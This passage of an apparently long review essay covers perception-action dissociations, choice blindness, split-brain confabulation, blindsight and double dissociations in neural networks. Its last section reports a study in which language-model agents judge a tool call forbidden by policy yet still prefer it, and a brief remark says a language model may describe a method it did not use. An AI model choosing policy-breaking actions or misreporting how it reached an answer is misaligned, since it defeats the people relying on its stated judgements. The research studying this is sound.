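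Equal errors don't prove that there is only one estimate, either. Like the delivery robot's smudged camera, an illusion that arises before the two streams separate could affect both. But the original argument would still fail, because Aglioti and his colleagues claimed that the dorsal stream measures the disc without regard to its surroundings.

### One display or two?

Whitwell and Goodale replied that Kopiske's team had used the wrong display. The team showed one disc with its circles at a time, but Whitwell and Goodale held that only two displays side by side, as in the 1995 experiment, could test the theory. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *Do visual illusions affect grasping?*, pointed out that Goodale's own group had earlier used single displays for this purpose. They also noted that Whitwell and Goodale no longer disputed that a single display affects grasping about as much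 as perception, or that avoiding obstacles fails to explain the effect on grasping.

The main remaining support for the split was a 1998 experiment by Haffenden and Goodale that used two displays. Kopiske and colleagues were wary of it because its two measures of perception disagreed, and they asked for a replication before anyone relied on it. The illusion was about 2.4 mm when people matched the discs but about 4.7 mm when they showed the size with their fingers, even after correction for slope.

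In *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023) used the paired display again, tracking the eyes and hands of 24 students. On average, one disc had to be 2.6 mm larger than the other for the two to look the same. The illusion had a similar effect when the students showed a disc's size with finger and thumb, but no measurable effect on their grip. Correcting for slope did not change this conclusion.

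The eye tracking tested whether attention could explain the split between judging and grasping. On that account, people look back and forth between the displays when they judge, which strengthens the illusion, and look only at the target when they grasp. They should therefore look back and forth more when showing a disc's size with their fingers than when grasping it. Instead, they did so less before the movement began, and there was no reliable difference during the movement.

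This is the strongest recent result for the two-streams theory, because it answers the objection about slopes and its two perceptual measures agree. But the study is far smaller than the one by Kopiske's team, and it leaves unexplained why the grip is distorted with a single display. If the dorsal stream doesn't use a disc's surroundings, it shouldn't use them there either. Whitwell and his co-authors argue that removing the second display takes away larger patterns that the perceptual system uses, but that would explain only why perception is less distorted with a single display.

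### Size, position and moving targets

The split may depend on whether each task needs an object's size or the positions of its edges. In *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020) used a different illusion, which changed judgements of size by about 10% but didn't affect grasping. In their view, a grasp moves each finger to a position on the object, so the brain needn't compute the object's size. Most size illusions don't change the perceived positions of the edges. Smeets and his colleagues suggest that the Ebbinghaus illusion affects grip because, unusually, it changes perceived positions as well as perceived size.

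An object's size should equal the distance between its edges, but the brain's estimates of size and position needn't agree. On this account, reports and grasps could differ because reports use size and grasps use positions, even without separate systems for perception and action. This explanation fits healthy people better than DF, who had no trouble putting her fingers on the edges of a block but couldn't hold them the same distance apart in the air.

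Eye movements show a much larger split between perception and action than any of the grasping studies. Lisi and Cavanagh (2015), in *Dissociation between the Perceptual and Saccadic Localization of Moving Objects*, used the double-drift illusion, in which a striped patch moves along a straight path in the corner of the viewer's eye while its stripes drift sideways. The patch seems to follow a path that can differ from the real one by 45 degrees or more. But when people made a *saccade*, a quick jump of the eyes to a new target, their eyes landed along the real path.

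Lisi and Cavanagh attribute this to a difference in how long each system gathers information. The sideways drift adds a small error to perceived position at each moment, and these errors build up in perception but not in the system that directs the saccade. This resembles the theory's contrast between a dorsal stream that uses current information and a ventral stream that relies on stored information.

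But the illusion affects hand movements more than eye movements. In a follow-up, *Different spatial representations guide eye and hand movements* (2017), Lisi and Cavanagh had people either look at or point to targets flashed on the drifting patch. Saccades again went to the real location, while pointing movements shifted well over half as far as the perceived location did. A single system for action couldn't easily produce both results. The *Two-Wrongs model* (2015) adds the caution that, in the Roelofs illusion, a distorted sense of straight ahead can make reports and movements differ without separate pathways.

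### How much do the streams share?

Anatomists have found connections between the two streams in both directions, and Milner and Goodale never claimed that the streams work in isolation. DF's failures suggest what the ventral stream normally supplies to the dorsal stream. When she tried to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole, she succeeded about half the time, and her errors were almost always about 90 degrees. She seems to have lined the object up with one bar of the T without combining the two bars into a shape. She also couldn't set her grip to pick up a transparent disc by putting her fingers through three holes in it. Milner concludes that such skilled actions need help from the ventral stream, and he describes information passing the other way for some aspects of seeing objects in three dimensions.

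If the dorsal stream can use ventral information, the theory is a more plausible account of ordinary behaviour but harder to test. When an illusion affects the hand, a defender can say that the dorsal stream used ventral information, and when it doesn't, the defender can say that the dorsal stream worked alone. The theory makes firm predictions only if it specifies in advance which actions need ventral information. It did so for delayed grasps, but Milner acknowledges that it didn't for tasks like the one with the T-shaped hole.

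Other psychologists assume that perception and action share a code. According to *common coding theory*, which Prinz set out in *Perception and Action Planning* (1997), the brain represents a planned action by the effects the person expects to perceive, in the same format it uses for events the person sees. Preparing an action should therefore interfere with perceiving something similar. Müsseler and Hommel found in 1997 that people about to press a left-hand key were worse at identifying a briefly shown arrow if it pointed left than if it pointed right.

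This idea and the two-streams theory mostly concern different stages of perception and action, so they conflict less than they appear to. *The Theory of Event Coding* (Hommel, Müsseler and colleagues, 2001) limits the shared code to late perception and early planning, and leaves out the fine control of a movement under way. The shared code would cover DF's decision to post a card but not the turn of her wrist on the way to the slot. A person could therefore use one representation to choose an action and another to carry it out.

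*Modal and amodal cognition* (2023) considers a similar division, in which planning starts from representations that aren't tied to a particular sense and control relies more on ones that are. It finds the evidence from action mixed. Besides the Ebbinghaus results, it discusses Weber's law, under which the smallest size difference people can notice between two objects grows in proportion to the objects' size. Several studies reported that perception follows this law and grasping doesn't, but Bhatia and colleagues later argued that grasping follows it too once the analysis corrects for methodological problems.

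### Where the dispute stands

Researchers still describe the evidence in very different ways. *Varieties of imagery and perception* (2025) says that numerous studies have convincingly shown two visual systems, although it describes the older division between "what" and "where". *From Multimodal Sensorimotor Integration to Semantic Networks* (2025) says there is growing evidence that the two-stream model needs an update. *Perception—Action dissociations depend on factors that affect multisensory processing* (2024) accepts that the visual areas fall into two groups but calls the behavioural evidence for a split between perception and action controversial.

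Much of this disagreement disappears once the claims are separated. Few people dispute that there are two anatomical routes, or that DF can grasp objects whose width she can't report. The most doubtful claim is that illusions that affect what healthy people see generally don't affect their hand movements. Both sides have accepted since 2016 that a single Ebbinghaus display affects both. Paired displays and some other illusions still affect perception and action differently, and the cause is unsettled. The double-drift results suggest that even the division between perception and action may be drawn in the wrong place, since pointing in that illusion is more like what people see than like their eye movements.

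## Do people's accounts of themselves come from what moved them?

DF couldn't report the width of a block, even though her hand opened to fit it, but a ruler was enough to check her answer. When people explain why they chose something or where they meant to move, there is usually nothing to check their explanation against. Psychologists have found a few ways to test such explanations by keeping a separate record of what a person chose, saw or did, and comparing it with what the person says.

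### Defending a choice that nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. On some trials, the participant then picked it up and explained the choice. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used hidden duplicate cards to hand over the face the participant had just rejected.

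Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Even when they could take as long as they liked and the two women looked little alike, they noticed no more than 27%. Adding the swaps they identified in an interview afterwards brought the overall figure to at most 26%. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted a swap like this.

When people didn't notice the swap, they usually gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. Raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which followed a swap, and found no difference between those that did and those that didn't. Some reasons can't have caused the choice because they applied only to the face in the participant's hand, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman cited the other woman's dark hair. But a few people's explanations still reflected their original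 choice. They gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also make up their reasons for ordinary choices. The experiment can't show whether they do. If someone is holding the picture she really chose and mentions the face's dark hair, she may be remembering why she chose it or just describing what she sees, and she would say the same thing in either case.

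Later researchers have found the effect in other kinds of decision. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms, and its title rules out the simplest explanation, that people just forget. The main challenge to the word "blindness" comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), which presents evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that they covertly detect swaps they don't mention. Johansson's team had counted a swap as noticed only if people showed signs of noticing at the time or identified it in the interview, and expected that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them. If covert detection is common, people are less blind than the name suggests, but there is a wider gap between what their brains register and what they say.

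People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people rejected the face they had wanted, with very high confidence, when they had reached it through the wrong action. So when people judge whether an outcome is the one they chose, their record of how they moved can outweigh their preference. These mistaken rejections also changed people's later preferences, so a false account of a choice can help cause later choices.

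### Explaining what the other hemisphere started

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each hemisphere controls the opposite hand and receives visual input from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues prompted actions through the right hemisphere in these patients, then asked them to explain what they had done.

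In their best-known experiment, a patient saw a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. He then chose a related picture with each hand, a chicken with his right and a shovel with his left. When the experimenter asked him why, he began, "Oh, that's simple," according to *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*. He said that the claw went with the chicken and that he needed the shovel to clean out the chicken coop. On the standard account, he explained the chicken correctly but made up his reason for choosing the shovel, because the snowy scene had reached only his right hemisphere.

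Another test involved a patient who could read with his right hemisphere. *A little history goes a long way* (2020) describes how experimenters flashed the command "stand up" on his left. When they asked why he had stood up, he said he had needed to stretch.

Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that produces a plausible explanation from whatever information is available to it. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* notes that the patient with the shovel could have said "I don't know" but drew on background knowledge instead. He could presumably see his hand on the shovel, and he had just seen a claw. A stranger who knew those two facts might well have given the same explanation about the coop.

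More recent work has weakened the idea that surgery leaves two separate perceivers, only one of whom can talk. According to the review *Split-Brain* (2020), every patient tested so far can accurately report, with either hand or in words, that something has appeared anywhere in the visual field, and where. When earlier patients said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify or name what was there. The review also concludes that perception is more divided than responding. Patients' performance depends heavily on which side an object appears on, but little or not at all on whether they answer with the left hand, the right hand or speech. *Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in one patient, whose automatic visual processes were split while his conscious ones remained unified.

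The coop story is compatible with some of this evidence, because it requires only that the patient's speech had no access to what the left-hand picture showed. A person can know that something appeared without knowing that it was snow. But if it generally matters so little how patients respond, a left hand that acts on a picture the patient can't talk about may be less typical than textbook accounts suggest. Some patients' brains may also have reorganised. The experiment is good evidence that a person can sincerely explain an action without having access to its cause, but weaker evidence about how divided brains usually work.

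### Aiming one way and reaching another

Experiments on motor adaptation can measure, in degrees, how much of a person's movement their report accounts for. The participant moves a cursor towards a target, and the computer rotates the cursor's path by a fixed angle, so that the cursor misses if the participant moves straight at the target.

Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, arranged eight targets in a circle, 45° apart, and rotated the cursor's path 45° counterclockwise. After participants had missed twice, the researchers told one group about the rotation and how to counter it by aiming at the next target clockwise. This worked immediately, but as people continued, the cursor drifted away from the proper target and towards the neighbour they were aiming at.

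Mazzoni and Krakauer attribute this to a prediction the brain makes about each movement. Someone who aims at the neighbouring target implicitly predicts that the cursor will go there, but it lands 45° away. The motor system treats the difference as an error and corrects for it, even though the strategy depends on it, so the hand turns further and further clockwise of the aim. At first, people who used the strategy adapted about as fast as a second group who had none. In interviews afterwards, the people who had used the strategy all described their frustration at getting worse, and none of them could say what was going wrong.

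Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, measured where people said they would aim and where their hand went on the same trial. They surrounded the target with 63 numbered landmarks, 5.625° apart. Before each of 320 reaches with the cursor rotated 45° counterclockwise, 30 of the 60 participants named the landmark they would aim at. Nobody told them about the rotation.

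Suppose that late in training a participant says "three", meaning the third landmark clockwise from the target. Counting clockwise angles as positive, her stated aim is 3 × 5.625° = 16.9°. Her hand then moves at 43°. The rest of the calculation is subtraction:

- implicit drift = hand − stated aim = 43° − 16.9° = 26.1°
- cursor error = hand − rotation = 43° − 45° = −2°

The cursor lands 2° from the centre of the target, close enough to count as a hit. Her report of her aim was true, and the aim helped move her hand, but it accounts for only about 39% of the hand's angle. The drift in this example is close to the real average of 26.2° at the end of training among people who saw the cursor only at the end of each reach. For those who saw it throughout, the average was 33.9°.

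The drift continues even when she hits the target. She aimed at 16.9° and saw the cursor arrive at −2°, so her motor system still has a mismatch of 18.9° to correct. As the drift grows, she has to aim closer to the target to keep hitting it. Early in training, when the drift was only 4°, she would have had to aim at landmark seven (39.4°) to move her hand in almost the same direction. She can therefore make two nearly identical movements and truthfully report very different aims.

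Taylor and colleagues checked the subtraction by turning off the rotation, hiding the cursor and telling everyone to aim straight at the target. People who had been reporting their aims still moved their hands 21.5° or 25.8° clockwise on average, depending on how they had seen the cursor during training. These figures are a little lower than the ones from subtraction, partly because the drift fades quickly. Across individuals, though, the two measures correlated only weakly (0.36).

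The method also assumes that the deliberate and automatic parts add up to the total change in reach. Chen and Taylor (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the explicit-implicit additivity assumption in visuomotor adaptation* by comparing reaches in which people used their strategy with reaches in which they withheld it. In the group that reported their aims, the deliberate part was 26.2° and the automatic part was 13.2°. These sum to 39.4°, but people turned their reaches by 43.8°. The two parts did trade off, since people who relied more on strategy showed less drift. A gap of four or five degrees makes any single subtraction imprecise, but it is much too small to account for a drift of 26°.

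Practice doesn't seem to make the adjustment fully automatic either. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, Wilterson and Taylor (2021) found that the drift still levelled off over five days of training.

### Is blindsight unconscious, or just cautious?

Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. Some of these patients say they see nothing there but can guess correctly what is there, which is called blindsight. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early tests of a patient known as DB. He was only roughly accurate when he moved his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, but much more accurate when he reached for it with a finger. He also did well above chance at telling an X from an O. According to *Unconscious knowledge*,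 other patients can grasp objects in the blind area or walk round obstacles.

DB's correct guess of "X" is a report about the world, and it conflicts with his report about himself, that he sees nothing. Phillips (2020) argues that such patients do see consciously, but so poorly and strangely that they are reluctant to call it seeing.

His argument depends on the difference between yes/no questions and forced choices. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* explains that researchers usually measure awareness with the former and ability with the latter. Suppose a flash raises the average of some internal signal from 0 to 1, and the signal varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A cautious patient who reports a flash only when the signal exceeds 3 will report about 2% of flashes. If the experimenter instead asks which of two moments contained the flash, the patient can pick the moment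 with the stronger signal and will be right about 76% of the time. The same weak signal can therefore make a patient seem blind when asked a yes/no question but sighted when given a forced choice.

Some evidence fits this. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual signs of blindsight in a patient called GR, but a third experiment suggested that she had severely degraded conscious vision. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, studied a patient whose left primary visual cortex was completely destroyed, and found that whether she appeared to have blindsight or degraded conscious vision depended on how they measured her awareness. *The nature of blindsight* (2022) notes that some patients do better when asked whether they are "aware" of something than when asked whether they "see" it.

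*From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception*, however, cites work in which patients did better on the blind side than on the normal side for certain stimuli, which is odd if blindsight is only a weaker version of ordinary sight. Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply to Phillips that a shift in the criterion may itself be a change in perception and not just in willingness to answer. On that view, a signal below the criterion could be one the patient truly doesn't experience. *Better methods won't achieve consensus* argues that improved experiments won't settle the dispute until researchers agree on how sensitivity and bias relate to consciousness.

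If Phillips is right, blindsight needn't involve separate representations. The patient's guesses and denials could come from one signal, with a higher threshold for saying he sees something than for guessing. If Phillips's critics are right, some of the information behind the guesses never reaches the patient's awareness. In both cases, the patient's report that he sees nothing is a poor guide to what his hand can do.

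### Where the words come from

A patient with blindsight reports too little, and a person who names a landmark before moving gives a true but partial account. The photograph and shovel experiments show that people can also explain an act fluently afterwards, using information that played no part in causing it. Similarly, a language model can describe the schoolbook method for a sum it worked out another way.

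Listeners can't rely on confidence or detail to catch such explanations, since raters in the face experiment found as much of both in explanations given after a swap as in those given without one. A correct explanation doesn't prove that the speaker had access to what moved them either. The man who explained the chicken correctly could have worked out his answer by looking at the cards, as he seems to have done with his explanation about the coop.

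## Does a split in behaviour show separate parts inside?

Much of the case for separate representations in people rests on double dissociations. Written out as steps, the argument runs:

1. One patient does badly at task A and well at task B.
2. Another patient does badly at B and well at A.
3. If A and B depended on exactly the same parts of the brain, damage couldn't spare each of them in turn.
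4. So A needs a part that B doesn't need, and B needs a part that A doesn't need.
5. Those parts hold separate representations.

*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a classic pair of cases from reading. Patient KT could read every regular word and made-up word in the tests but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. WB's results rule out the possibility that KT failed on irregular words simply because they are harder to read than made-up ones. Some psychologists concluded that the brain has one module for pronunciation rules and another for known words.

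Step 3 can fail if the patients differ in how severe their damage is. Suppose a mildly damaged patient scores 90% on A and 70% on B, and a severely damaged one scores 20% on A and 40% on B. The first does better on A than on B and the second does the reverse, but a single resource could produce all four scores if performance on A falls faster than performance on B as the resource runs out. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. A warning sign is that the first patient beats the second at both tasks. DF and R.V. don't fit this pattern, because each was clearly better than the other at one task.

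Step 5 fails even for the delivery robot with a single representation of the door. If an engineer damages the component that turns this representation into answers, the robot drives well but answers badly. If the engineer damages the component that turns it into wheel commands, the reverse happens. The two components are separate, but they use the same representation.

### Plaut's damaged network

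Plaut's counterexample is more surprising because his network has only one task, reading words aloud. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, trained it on 40 four-letter words, half of them concrete (TART, ROPE) and half abstract (TACT, ROLE). Activity passes from letter units through a hidden layer to 98 units that stand for features of meaning, and then to units for speech sounds. Ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and pull a roughly correct meaning towards the exact one. Plaut and Shallice gave the concrete words more features, on the theory that their meanings are richer.

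They then cut connections at random, with fifty separate lesions for each site and severity. Here are two of the average results, beside the scores of two patients whom Bullinaria describes:

| | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patient PW | 67% | 13% |
| Network with 20% of the connections from letters to the hidden layer cut | 53% | 25% |
| Patient CAV | 36% | 55% |
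| Network with 70% of the connections from meaning to clean-up units cut | 28% | 43% |

Each damaged network does better than the other on one kind of word, so differing amounts of damage to a single resource don't explain the result. The network has no separate modules for concrete and abstract words, and the same 98 units represent the meanings of all 40 words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, standard neuropsychological reasoning would still infer such modules from the result.

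Concrete words rely on clean-up more than abstract words do. A concrete word has many features, which strongly activate the clean-up units, so these units can repair its meaning when damaged letter connections garble it. An abstract word activates them weakly and gets little repair. Severe damage to the clean-up connections therefore impairs the reading of most concrete words, which the network learned to read with this help, while many abstract words are still read correctly without it. When only 20% of these connections were cut, the network read 79% of each kind of word correctly.

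In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) used this network to test whether a double dissociation implies separate modules. He concluded that the specialisation behind the double dissociation isn't related to the network's structure in an obvious way. He also found that individual lesions of equal size varied so much in their effects that damage to either pathway could produce either pattern, which makes it risky to draw conclusions from single patients.

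Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two damaged sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so it isn't surprising that damaging them has opposite effects. His simulations with Chater suggested that a network without such distinct sites, if it is large enough, generally produces dissociations in only one direction. Small networks can mislead because a single unit may matter so much that it acts as a module. But he allows that a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation if exceptions to a rule are common in its training and items that follow the rule are rare.

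On either view, a double dissociation can be good evidence that two sites do different work. But it doesn't show that one site represents concrete words and the other abstract ones. That conclusion would be wrong for Plaut's network.

Chance can also produce a convincing pair of cases. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and mechanism, and argued that they were just the tails of a bell curve. Suppose random damage to such a network changes its scores on two tasks equally on average, and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Among 1,000 damaged copies, about 23 will score more than 20 points higher on the first task, and about 23 will score more than 20 points higher on the second. As Bullinaria notes, the best-known patients are those with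 the clearest dissociations, so the published cases are likely to come from the tails.

Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't a reliable general method for uncovering cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence. For DF, that evidence includes brain scans and the known connections of the two visual streams.

### The Roelofs illusion

Some illusions also seem to show that movements use a better estimate of an object's position than reports do, because people misreport where the object is but move to it accurately. The Roelofs illusion seemed to be a clear example. In a dark room, a small target appears inside a large frame that is off to one side. People report that the target is further towards the other side than it is, but they can point to it accurately.

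Dassonville and Bala (2004), in *Perception, Action, and Roelofs Effect*, found that a single distorted sense of straight ahead could explain both results. Similarly, a robot whose compass reads 5° too high will report that a door at a bearing of 90° is at 95°. If it then uses the same compass to drive at 95°, it will actually drive at 90° and reach the door, even though its report was wrong.

Ten students took part in each experiment. A red frame, 21° wide, appeared either centred or shifted 5° to the left or right, and a red spot flashed inside it at one of five positions. The students had learned these positions and reported where the spot was by pressing one of five keys. Their reports differed by 1.47° on average between the left and right frames. Another group looked at where the spot had been as soon as it vanished, and for them the difference was −0.01°.

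The next experiment had no spot. When the students were told to look straight ahead, their gaze shifted towards the frame, by 1.08° in total between the left and right frames. When they had to look at the remembered positions, it shifted towards the frame by a total of 1.61°.

Suppose a frame on the left pulls a person's sense of straight ahead half a degree to the left. A spot that is straight ahead then seems half a degree to the right. The person reports its position wrongly, because the five remembered positions have also moved left and the spot seems to match one further right. But an eye movement still lands on the spot, because it is aimed half a degree to the right of a midline that is half a degree too far left, so the two errors cancel.

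The shift in the remembered positions predicts an error of 1.61° in the reports, close to the measured 1.47°. The shift in straight ahead alone was smaller, but with ten people per experiment, the difference could easily be noise.

Dassonville and Bala used a delay to test their account against the theory of separate systems. When people waited four seconds in the dark before looking at the spot, their eye movements were off by 0.60°. Supporters of separate systems had explained a similar error in pointing by saying that the action system has no memory and must rely on perception for the position. On Dassonville and Bala's account, the sense of straight ahead drifts back towards normal once the frame disappears, and the remembered position of the spot shifts with it. They therefore left the frame on during the delay in half the trials. The error disappeared in those trials even though the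 wait was just as long, a result that the missing-memory explanation doesn't predict.

In another experiment, the target was the missing corner of a small rectangle. An action system that ignores context couldn't have found it, because only the other three corners showed where it was. People's immediate eye movements were still accurate, and a delay again introduced an error.

Dassonville and Bala note that their results don't settle whether perception and action share a map of space, because separate maps that the frame distorts equally would also fit. But the experiments do show that the original split was poor evidence against a shared map, since participants compared the spot with remembered positions when reporting but not when moving.

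### When does training produce separate parts?

An artificial network's training can be more informative here than its behaviour, because researchers know which tasks it had to learn. *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions* (Scholte, Losch and colleagues, 2017) describes early work on the older division between "what" and "where", in which Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) and Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) studied networks with one hidden layer. These networks learned an object's identity and location better when each hidden unit worked on only one of the two.

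This explains why separation might be useful, but doesn't show that it will arise by itself. Jacobs and his co-authors also found that it can arise when parts of a system compete to learn. One of their examples was the absolute value function, which equals x when x is positive and −x when x is negative. A system can learn this as two straight lines and a switch between them, which takes fewer parameters and less training than learning the whole function at once.

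Scholte and colleagues tested how the relation between two tasks affects how much of a network they share. They trained two copies of an image-recognition network on the same set of about half a million photographs, each with a three-letter label printed over it. Both copies had to name the object's narrow category, out of 234. One copy also had to name its broad category, out of 15, which is closely related to the narrow one. The other also had to identify the printed label, which has little to do with the object. To measure how much a unit contributed to each task, the researchers averaged out its activity and checked how the network's answers changed.

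In layers 2 to 5, units contributed much more equally to both tasks in the network with related tasks than in the network with unrelated tasks. The latter shared less and less between tasks towards its higher layers, although some units in every layer still served both. The networks differed in this way even though they recognised objects about equally well. The correct narrow category was missing from their five best guesses for 14.0% and 15.2% of the test images.

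Scholte and colleagues suggest that the brain's two visual streams arose in a similar way, because perception and action are mostly unrelated tasks. This explanation is harder to accept than their result. They assumed which pairs of tasks were related instead of measuring it, and they acknowledge that nobody has a clear definition of relatedness. Describing a cup and grasping it, for example, both require information about its shape. For the delivery robot, "Is the door locked?" and "Should I push?" depend on the same fact, so this experiment suggests a good deal of sharing between them.

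### Actors and critics

Many systems that learn from rewards have an *actor*, the policy that chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of the current state. During training, if an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat it. This design shows what happens when one system has to learn both to evaluate and to act, although the critic doesn't answer questions.

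Engineers can give the actor and critic a shared representation or *decouple* them by training a separate network for each. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent earns a higher reward for accepting good parts and rejecting defective ones, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The actor only needs to distinguish good parts from defective ones. A critic that assumes perfect decisions only needs the number of parts left. If each correct decision earns one point and later points count in full, three remaining parts are worth three points whether the next one is good or defective.

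The actor's representation omits how many parts are left, and the critic's omits whether the next part is defective, so neither can replace the other. An actor with only the critic's information could do no better than reject every part. The optimal-value abstraction of the corridor did contain the best action, because it recorded the value of every action, whereas this critic records only the value of the state.

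Garcin and colleagues then trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with varying levels. They measured how much information each representation carried about several things. For one common training algorithm, decoupling changed the amounts as follows, compared with a shared representation:

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
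| the value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| which action the agent took between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
| whether two moments are successive | −96% | +324% |

The decoupled agent also outperformed a shared one with four times as many parameters, so the benefit doesn't come just from a larger network.

They also suggest that a shared representation generally can't be optimal for both components. This depends partly on their definition of optimal, which also requires a representation to be as small as possible. A representation that recorded both the defect and the number of remaining parts would support perfect decisions and perfect value estimates, but it would be larger than either component needs. Their case against sharing is therefore strongest when capacity is limited. The engineers separated the two networks before training, so the experiment shows how separate networks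 specialise but doesn't show that a shared network would split.

The 37% rise in the actor's information about value is odd because nothing in its training directly rewards it for representing value. Garcin and colleagues traced the rise to the critic's influence on which actions the agent learned to take. The agent's new actions led to observations that contained more information about value, and the actor encoded about the same fraction of it as before. So a probe could find the same information in both networks even though they share no parameters.

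### Models of the visual streams

Information can also travel between separate parts. In *ReGraph*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a model with a "what" stream and a "where" stream and trained it to recognise actions in short videos. Its accuracy was 60.4% with the "what" stream alone, 71.7% with the "where" stream alone, and 72.3% with both streams but no connection between them. Accuracy rose to 74.6% when the "where" stream could send signals to the "what" stream.

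The connection also changed what a probe could find. Kang and colleagues trained probes on the streams' activity and tested them in unfamiliar contexts. At the third layer of the "what" stream, accuracy was 59% without the connection and 96% with it. Someone who probed only the connected "what" stream might conclude that this stream had computed the information by itself.

How separate two systems look also depends on the measure. *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) compared artificial vision networks with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. By two standard measures, which ignore how a system divides information among its individual units, the networks resembled the ventral stream, the dorsal stream and a third stream involved in social perception. By a measure that takes this division into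 account, the networks matched the ventral stream much more closely than the other two. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that two systems organise information in the same way.

### What would justify saying "two representations"?

Artificial agents allow better tests than patients do, because researchers can make identical copies of a network and change one thing in each. Good evidence that an agent reports and acts from two representations of a fact would include the following:

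- The question and the action depend on the same fact at the same moment, and the researchers have checked that a shared error can't spoil one and cancel out in the other.
- One edit changes only the answer and another changes only the action. Both results hold over a range of edit strengths, so that they don't depend on how much damage each edit does.
- The edits change what the agent represents. If editing "locked" to "unlocked" makes the agent answer other questions as though the door were open, the edit has probably reached a representation. If the answers merely become garbled, it may have damaged the component that produces them.
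- The pattern appears on average over many edits and in several separately trained copies of the agent, including the copies where it is weak.
- The researchers have traced both representations back through the network. Two late representations may be copies of a single earlier one, in which case an error in the earlier one will still affect both the report and the action.

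## Do language-model agents judge and act from the same internal variables?

A language model may correctly judge that an action is forbidden and still prefer it. Chen and colleagues consider two explanations. One is *information loss*, in which the information the model used to reach its judgement fades when it chooses an action. The other is *weak control*, in which the information is still there but the internal variables that drive the judgement have little influence on the choice. Making a model better at recognising forbidden actions should help with information loss but may do nothing about weak control.

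### Judging a tool call and choosing one

Chen and colleagues wrote scenarios set in a simulated workplace where an agent manages code, data and access rights. Each scenario contains a user's request, some facts and a list of tool calls, which are commands the agent can issue to other software. In the most important scenarios, one of these calls would work but break a stated policy, such as a rule about consent or who may receive data. In one prompt, the researchers ask the model to judge that call by answering ALLOW or BLOCK. In another, they give it the same scenario and ask for the next action.

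They used three models whose internal activity outsiders can inspect and edit: Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For each model, they measured the judgement as a margin between the two answers:

m_J = log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK)

A model that gives BLOCK a probability of 0.8 and ALLOW a probability of 0.2 has a margin of log 0.25, or about −1.4. The negative sign means it favours BLOCK. The margin for the action is

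m_A = ℓ(target) − log Σ exp ℓ(alternative)

Here the target is the forbidden call, the sum is over the other available calls, and ℓ is the log probability of a call's text divided by the text's length. Suppose ℓ is −0.5 for the forbidden call and −1.0 and −1.5 for two alternatives. The margin is then about 0.03, so the forbidden call scores slightly higher than the two alternatives combined.

Qwen judged the forbidden call correctly but still preferred it in 16 of 60 test scenarios, Mistral in 35, and Gemma in all 60. These preferences come from scores for a fixed list of calls, and the models didn't execute any of them. An agent in real use might do something not on the list, such as asking the user first.

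To test for information loss, Chen and colleagues trained a probe on activity from the judgement prompt to tell permitted calls from forbidden ones. They then applied the same probe, without retraining, to activity from the action prompt. They had removed the words ALLOW and BLOCK, so the probe couldn't rely on them, and they tested it on kinds of policy it hadn't been trained on.

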